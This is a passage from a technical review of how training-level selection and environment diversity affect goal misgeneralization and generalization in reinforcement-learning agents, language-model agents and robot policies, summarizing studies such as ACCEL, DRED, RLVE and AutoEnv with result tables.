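In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels there have 3 chests instead of 10, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return in them by chance. If an agent wastes time on keys and has never opened more than one chest in such a level, the practical estimate treats one chest as the best possible result, even though the agent could quickly open all three. If the agent usually opens one, its estimated regret is close to zero, so the adversary passes over a level that would reveal the agent's wrong goal.

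Editing seems to have made the problem worse. ACCEL copies the levels with the highest estimated regret, so biased estimates make it multiply the wrong levels. Level replay, which can only repeat what the generator produces, was affected less. ACCEL did well in the same game when it used exact regret, so the problem came from the estimates rather than the objective.

The practical estimate could have failed in the mazes for the same reason. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, its highest return there is zero, so its estimated regret is also zero. The method presumably worked because mice that still acted partly at random reached the cheese often enough even when it had been moved. An agent that pursued its proxy goal more reliably might be harder to correct.

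Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that this gets worse in larger environments. They propose an estimate based on negative advantages, which occur where the agent did worse than its critic predicted. It outperformed existing estimates, and when combined with a generator that gets more frequent feedback, it consistently beat existing methods. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, reduce the number of levels the agent has to play by giving the adversary a summary of the agent's abilities. Both papers aim to improve general performance, so it is uncertain whether their methods would prevent a failure like the one with the keys.

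*Dreaming in Code* picks levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always, instead of estimating regret. This makes sense for building skill, since the agent can learn little from levels it always or never solves, but it could be a poor way to correct a wrong goal. If a mouse never fetches the cheese in mazes where it has been moved, its success rate there is zero, so this rule would treat those mazes as too hard and skip them.

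Any adaptive method also makes training less stable. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the chosen levels determine what the agent learns, and the agent's behavior determines which levels come next.

### Different levels instead of difficult ones

Two levels with high regret may be almost the same, in which case training on one makes the other redundant. Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, therefore select levels for their difference from one another. They run the current agent in each level and record which situations it encounters and what it does there. The distance between two levels is the Wasserstein distance between these records,

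W = ( min_ψ E_{(x,y)∼ψ} [ d(x, y)ᵖ ] )^{1/p},

where ψ is a way of pairing the samples x from one level with the samples y from the other, and d is the distance between two samples. It measures how far one set of samples would have to move to match the other. A new level's score is its distance to the nearest level in the buffer, and the levels with the highest scores stay.

The agents trained in small random mazes and were then tested on eight mazes designed by people. Selecting levels for difference alone did as well as robust level replay or better, and combining difference with estimated regret beat it by more than 20%. With a simulated two-legged walker, difference alone won on five of six terrains. Li and colleagues conclude that diversity contributes more than regret. But they used only an estimate of regret, and with a better estimate, regret might contribute more than diversity.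 *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li and Li, 2023) instead compares levels by their most representative states.

Neither study tested for wrong goals, and choosing environments only for how much they differ may not prevent them. A mouse that ignores the cheese takes the same route wherever the cheese is. If the records contain only the mouse's positions and moves, they will be the same after the cheese is moved. Even if they contain the whole image, moving the cheese may count no more than moving a wall. The measure doesn't include reward, so it can't identify the one difference that matters for the goal.

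### Levels that no longer resemble the task

Choosing levels freely can also destroy clues that the agent should use. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) uses caves in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it, so the best policy is to search where there is more moss. Some methods trained agents on 512 sample caves, while domain randomization, robust level replay and ACCEL could place moss, lava and walls anywhere.

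Agents trained by these three methods did poorly in new caves of the intended kind. An earlier version of the study, *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, reports that the agents tended to do well on their training levels, and likens the result to goal misgeneralization. When moss can be anywhere, it gives no information about the goal, so following it presumably did not help the agents.

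The corner in the cheese game and the moss in the caves both merely correlate with the goal. Which one is misleading and which is useful depends on where the designer wants the agent to work, not on anything in the levels themselves. The theorem is also weaker when the agent can't see everything. In the caves, for example, no single policy can be best both where moss is near the goal and where it is far away.

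Garcin and colleagues trained a generator on the 512 sample caves so that new levels would keep the same regularities. In new caves, their agents earned 1.2 times as much reward as agents trained with the next best method. However, this approach could also preserve a misleading cue if every sample contained it.

### What do these agents represent?

All the evidence so far about goals concerns behavior, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not probe or edit their networks.

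Some agents trained on chosen levels seem to have learned a general strategy. The replay-trained agent in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* solved mazes by roughly following the right-hand wall. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), ACCEL agents solved a much larger maze 53% of the time, compared with 25% for level replay, and the successful ones roughly followed the left-hand wall. These results are good evidence that the agents did not just memorize mazes. But following a wall requires only a view of the nearby squares, so an agent may be able to solve very different mazes without representing a map or the goal's location.

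*DRED* comes closest to measuring representations. Garcin and colleagues trained Procgen agents on 200 fixed levels and used a linear probe to identify the current level from the last layer shared by the actor and critic. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. One group of agents trained on all levels equally, while another trained more on levels where the critic's predictions were poor (the original form of prioritized level replay).

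| Game | Probe accuracy, equal → prioritized | Score on new levels, equal → prioritized |
|---|---|---|
| Bossfight | 60% → 7% | 7.4 → 9.0 |
| Bigfish | 67% → 17% | 4.2 → 11.5 |
| CoinRun | 22% → 14% | 8.7 → 8.9 |
| Maze | 66% → 70% | 5.3 → 5.6 |
| Dodgeball | 45% → 63% | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| Average of 16 games | 49% → 35% | 100 → 130 (rescaled) |

The researchers argue that recognizing a level helps the critic predict returns, so avoiding levels where its predictions are accurate also avoids levels the network has begun to memorize. The average results fit this argument, but in Dodgeball the agents improved on new levels while their network encoded more about which level they were in. When the researchers instead prioritized levels that were hard for the probe to identify, the probe's accuracy fell to 19%, but the agents scored slightly lower on new levels than when they practiced all levels equally.

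These measurements come from a fixed set of levels and use the critic's error instead of regret, so they may not apply to ACCEL. They also don't show what goal the agent has, because a network could hold no information about which maze it is in and still send the mouse to the corner every time.

Probes and activation patching could show whether choosing levels by regret makes a network encode the cheese or only makes the policy use an encoding that random training also produces. The corner game with 1% distinguishing levels would be a good test, because domain randomization and the regret-based methods used the same level generator but produced agents with different goals. Choosing levels by regret should also weaken the corner's influence more than random sampling does, since mazes where the mouse still goes to the corner instead of the cheese have high regret and come up again. That pressure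 ends once the mouse gets the cheese in every available maze, so even this training might only outweigh the corner's influence rather than remove it.

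## Do the same patterns appear in language-model agents and robots?

A CoinRun agent starts with random weights, so it learns what to represent from the levels it plays. A language-model agent has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so it has some representation of keys, shops and kitchens before it takes its first action. Further training may only change how it uses these representations. A clear goal feature inside such an agent is therefore weak evidence about the environments it trained in.

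The word "environment" also covers more for language-model agents. In the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an environment defines the actions an agent can take and returns observations and rewards. For example, an agent might write a reply or call a tool, then receive a web page or a point for a correct answer. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adding tasks from adding environments. A new shopping request on the same website is a new task, much like a new CoinRun level, while a website with different commands or consequences is a new environment. Two programs count as the same environment if no way of acting could reveal a difference between them, even if their code is very different. The survey describes measuring environment diversity as under-researched, and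 many studies simply count environments.

Two of the main studies train their agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the advantage of an attempt with return R is

A = (R − mean of the eight returns) / (standard deviation of the eight returns).

If two attempts receive a reward of 1 and six receive 0, the successes get an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from the task. There is no critic, so these networks don't hold information only to help a critic predict future reward, as the Procgen agents did with some level information.

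### Large gains in one environment, small ones in the next

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one of five text environments at a time and tested them in all five. The agent shops in a simulated online store (WebShop), answers questions using a search engine (SearchQA), crafts items as in the game Minecraft (TextCraft), does household chores (ALFWorld) or follows instructions in a grid world (BabyAI). The table gives the larger model's average scores out of 100.

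| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the larger model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points. Skills carried over much better to new tasks within the same environment, where the rules were familiar. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop requests, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

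The transcripts suggest why training in one environment can improve performance in another. The untrained model tended to paste a whole shopping request into WebShop's search box. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details, and its WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1.

BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that agents come to depend on the list and then struggle in environments without one. This would explain why the larger model's WebShop score fell to 10.3 after BabyAI training. But the smaller model's score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the list can't be the whole explanation. Training in BabyAI with the list hidden in some episodes would test their explanation directly.

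Training in a second environment did not reliably broaden an agent's skills. An agent that trained in WebShop and then TextCraft kept its WebShop score (86.5 before, 86.3 after) and did slightly better in TextCraft than an agent trained only there. But an agent that trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0 in WebShop, compared with 38.3 after TextCraft alone. An agent trained on a mix of all five environments did well in all of them. This shows that one network can learn them together, but it left no unfamiliar environment in which to test the agent.

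### When training in one environment harms the others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment and found mostly losses. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and a text version of Sokoban. They first trained the model on example episodes from every environment except Sokoban. They then trained each agent in a single environment, and its success rate fell in the other three.

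The two studies found opposite effects even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld lowered WebShop success from 38.3% to 30.5% in Liu and colleagues' experiment but raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model from 28.6 to 34.3. One plausible reason is that Liu and colleagues' model had already practiced in WebShop and so had specific skills to lose. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models, prompts and scoring.

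Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that predict smaller losses in an agent's other skills, and settled on two. The first is how much information each state contains, measured by the number of characters the agent reads. The second is how much planning the tasks need, measured by average episode length, with every failure counted as the maximum of 50 steps. Agents trained on Sokoban and SciWorld kept their other skills best, and both environments had long states (3,114 and 2,851 characters) and long episodes (44.0 and 43.5 steps). WebShop had long states but shorter episodes (33.9 steps), and ALFWorld had short states (1,572 characters). Realism didn't seem to matter, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved other skills better than ALFWorld, a realistic household.

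Four environments are too few to establish two causes. The planning measure is especially weak because it partly reflects how often the starting model fails, and it differs by only 1.5 steps between ALFWorld, which Liu and colleagues rate medium, and SciWorld, which they rate high. They call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

### Irrelevant text as a kind of randomization

To test whether the amount of information matters, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the states in about half of the training episodes. For example, a household agent might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor shows a shopping page, followed by a real page from WebShop. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same. The table gives success rates in unfamiliar environments, first for agents trained without the added text and then for agents trained with it.

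| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3% | 9.8 → 11.0% | 10.0 → 12.5% |
| WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8% | – | 9.0 → 11.8% | 13.8 → 15.5% |
| Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8% | 34.0 → 37.0% | – | 13.0 → 13.0% |

Seven of the nine rates rose, but eight of the nine were still below the starting model's. The added text therefore mostly reduced the damage from narrow training, and the model learned little from it that was useful elsewhere.

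Results were more mixed for another starting model, which had been trained only briefly in WebShop. The added text raised the success rate of an agent trained in ALFWorld from 15.2% to 23.8% in WebShop, but lowered it from 14.0% to 11.2% in Sokoban. The agent trained in WebShop also did worse in Sokoban with the added text. Liu and colleagues report overall improvements of 33% to 43% for this model, but their success rates imply 20% to 30%.

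These results support adding irrelevant text, but they don't show that the benefit comes from the amount of information. The added text also varied from state to state, so the agent practiced ignoring details that changed, much as a robot trained with visual randomization practices ignoring colors. Adding the same irrelevant sentence to every state would separate the two explanations. Nobody has tested the planning half of the hypothesis in this way, because changing how much planning a task needs usually means changing its rules.

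Liu and colleagues also found that agents usually kept more of their other skills when they wrote out their reasoning before acting. Without written reasoning, one agent trained in ALFWorld did slightly better there (77.0% versus 73.0%) but much worse in WebShop (0.8% versus 15.2%). They suggest that an agent that acts immediately can rely on patterns specific to its training environment. One exception was Sokoban, where agents trained in WebShop did better without reasoning. The researchers also turned reasoning off during the tests, so some of the losses may come from acting without reasoning rather than from training without it.

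### Are more environments better?

The clearest evidence that breadth helps comes from *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 400 text environments that use programs to generate problems and check answers. The problems include sorting lists of numbers, completing Sudoku puzzles and solving integrals. The problems in each environment get harder once the model solves 90% of those at the current top difficulty. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on larger and larger subsets of 256 others. Adding training environments consistently improved performance in the 50 unfamiliar ones.

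Training in all 400 environments raised one model's average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training with more than three times as much computation raised it by 0.49. The environments also had adjustable difficulty, which could have contributed to the gain, so the subset experiment is better evidence for the effect of breadth. Most of the environments pose single problems with a single answer, rather than tasks that require long sequences of actions with consequences.

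In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text, in environments that show the agent images. They increased the number of environments, drawn from a pool of 200, while keeping total computation fixed. Performance fluctuated and sometimes fell instead of improving steadily.

To test whether conflicting rules caused the lower scores, the researchers built two versions of the same environments, one with images and one with text descriptions of those images. In the text version, agents that each trained in one environment averaged 70.4, and a single agent trained in all of them averaged 69.5. In the image version, the averages were 48.4 and 43.2. The rules were the same in both versions, so the way the agents perceived the environments must have contributed to the larger loss with images.

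They then compared the weight changes that different environments call for. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for environments i and j, their similarity is

cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖).

When the similarity between two environments' gradients is negative, a small training step that improves the agent in one environment makes it worse in the other. The image version had more extreme similarities, including several strongly negative ones. These similarities are measured inside the network, but they describe the direction of training, not what the network represents.

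Zhu and colleagues argue that descriptions or code are a poor measure of diversity because two environments can look different and still exercise the same abilities. They collected 40 episodes from each environment and used another language model to divide them into abilities, such as identifying the position of a target. This produced 72 core abilities. They then chose environments one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

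λ₁ × (new abilities) − λ₂ × (similarity to chosen environments) − λ₃ × (gradient conflict),

where the λs set how much each part counts. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities. The table gives scores in held-out environments, for tasks with one action and then for tasks with several.

| Training environments | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
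| None | 13.8 / 9.5 | 16.3 / 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 / 8.3 | 19.6 / 12.5 |
| 30 chosen at random | 17.9 / 7.1 | 20.8 / 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by the method | 21.0 / 12.2 | 23.2 / 17.0 |

Training on the 30 selected environments worked better than training on all 200. When the researchers left out the conflict term, the method selected 34 environments, and the smaller model's score on tasks with several actions fell to 6.8, below its score before training. Choosing environments that don't conflict therefore seems to matter at least as much as covering many abilities.

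This result, however, applies to a fixed training budget. An agent with 200 environments gets much less practice in each than an agent with 30, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not have trained enough in some environments. Their measure is also based on what agents do, not on the environments' rules, so it would treat two environments with different rules as redundant if they called for the same abilities. The steady gains in *RLVE* fit these findings, since text environments conflicted less in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, but nobody has tested both collections under the same conditions.

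### Same rules, different words

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces 36 text environments with 358 levels, built so that rules are separate from appearance. One layer of code defines the rules, a second controls what the agent can observe, and a third turns the observation into words. An experimenter can change one layer without changing the others, which isn't possible with CoinRun's seeds.

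In some of these environments the words are deliberately misleading, with poison restoring health and water reducing it. When Zhang and colleagues reversed only the wording in ordinary environments, scores fell by 68.8%, so the agents evidently depended heavily on what the words normally mean. Yet seven language models scored higher on average in the misleading environments than in the ordinary ones (40.7% compared with 34.9%). The misleading environments also had different rules, so they were probably easier in other ways.

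This cue comes from pretraining. Nearly every text a model has read treats poison as harmful, and no amount of variety in layout would discourage an agent from doing the same. The agent would need training in which words don't reliably predict consequences, just as the CoinRun agents needed levels in which the coin was away from the end wall.

Zhang and colleagues also tested methods for improving agents from experience, nearly all of which rewrite the agent's instructions or code without changing the model's weights. On six environments, the best method raised the average score from 35.0% to 43.0%. Across all 36, the best method raised it only from 39.4% to 42.4%. They conclude that no fixed method suits a wide range of environments. That is plausible, since some methods helped in one environment and did harm in another, but the two experiments also used different language models and different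 numbers of methods. Choosing the best method separately for each environment would have given 47.8%, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the choices are made after seeing the results.

### A map inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They gave it grids drawn in text, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change how well it performed.

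A useless key did affect the model's behavior. In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one passed a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The agents in the keys-and-chests game also collected keys they didn't need, but they had learned to do so in that game. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this model associates keys with progress because of its earlier training, which would make the key another cue whose influence comes from outside the environment.

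They trained probes on the model's activity just before it began to reason, to see what it encoded about the grid. Given a square's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the square was a wall, open, the goal or the agent's position. A probe with a hidden layer was about 70% accurate on average. On 11 × 11 grids it was 75.7% accurate, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The positions it rated most likely for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. The model therefore seems to encode a rough map that locates the agent and goal better than the walls. The need for a more powerful probe leaves some doubt about how much of this map the model encodes and how much the probe computes.

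The decoded map also helps explain mistakes. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four directions often lead toward the goal. Comparing the same moves with randomly shifted maps would show how many.

After the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy at decoding the grid fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Predictions of five or more moves were more accurate before the reasoning. The model's activity just before an action therefore contains less information about the grid and more about the action, so a study that probed only that moment could wrongly conclude that the model had no map.

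Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, replacing the model's activations with those from grids in which the agent or goal had moved. Overwriting a single layer at the positions where probes had found the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they overwrote all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the action. Overwriting every layer at the description is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. The model encodes the map, but these tests don't show that it uses the copy the probes found.

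This study examined one finished model and didn't compare different kinds of training. No published study appears to compare the internal activity of language-model agents after narrow and broad reinforcement learning. A first comparison could use Liu and colleagues' agents, which come in pairs that differ only in whether training included irrelevant text. Probes could test whether the later layers of each agent encode that text, and patching could test whether it influences the next action. The comparison should include the starting model, since pretraining may already have taught it to ignore irrelevant sentences.

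### Robots that read the task from the background

Many robots now learn by copying demonstrations instead of maximizing reward, so for them a spurious cue is one that predicts the demonstrated action. A simulator that randomizes colors or friction usually draws each property independently of the task. In demonstrations collected by many laboratories, such properties may depend on the task, because each laboratory has its own room, cameras and objects.

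*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many sources. Each source was far less varied than common image collections, and images from different sources formed largely separate clusters. In simulation, three robot policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one source. They consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another source.

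A simple model shows how pooling sources creates such a shortcut. Let u be the task and v the camera viewpoint, and suppose the two are independent within each of two equally large sources that share no tasks or viewpoints. Their normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), is

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and C adds up the entropies of tasks and viewpoints within both sources. With one task and one viewpoint per source, C is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With eight equally common tasks and eight viewpoints per source, C is 12 and the value falls to 0.25.

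In both cases, the viewpoint provides one bit of information about which source an episode came from. But it now narrows the possible tasks only from 16 to 8, so the robot has to use the instruction to choose among those 8. Variety within sources makes the viewpoint shortcut insufficient, and overlap between sources can remove the correlation between viewpoint and task.

Xing and colleagues also derive a bound that reaches zero when both sources contain all the same tasks and viewpoints. This result seems to assume that the tasks and viewpoints also appear at similar frequencies in both sources. If task A and the left camera each appear in 90% of one source's episodes and 10% of the other's, 82% of left-camera episodes show task A.

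In simulated tests, researchers trained three kinds of policy on pairs of data sources, then swapped the sources' viewpoints. When the sources had little internal variety or were far apart, the policies chose their actions by viewpoint and never succeeded. More varied viewpoints or closer sources reduced this shortcut in all three. Policies gave up the shortcut before they began to succeed, so a policy can improve while its success rate is still zero. More object positions helped the two policies that received instructions but not the one that saw only images.

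More variety can also hurt performance. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, so that each viewpoint identified a single task, one policy's success under swapped conditions fell to zero. For ten equally common tasks, this change raises the information in the viewpoint from 1 bit to 3.3 bits.

The researchers tested remedies on a real robot arm using π₀, a policy already trained on large collections of robot data. They trained it further on one object seen from one camera and another object seen from a second camera, then swapped the cameras. People scored how strongly the policy responded to the camera view instead of the instruction, with 0 meaning not at all.

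| Further training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

In another real-world test, digitally swapping objects between scenes lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. The experiments were small, and adding the third object also added demonstrations, but the differences were large. π₀ learned a shortcut from a narrow dataset despite its broad earlier training.

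Adding the third object stopped the policy from following the camera when the camera and the instruction indicated different objects, even though the robot never saw either original object from the other camera in training. If the four combinations in that dataset were equally common, the camera still provided half a bit of information about the task, down from one bit, so the policy could have kept using it as a weaker cue. Xing and colleagues measured only behavior, so the camera may still have influenced the policy too weakly to change which object it chose.
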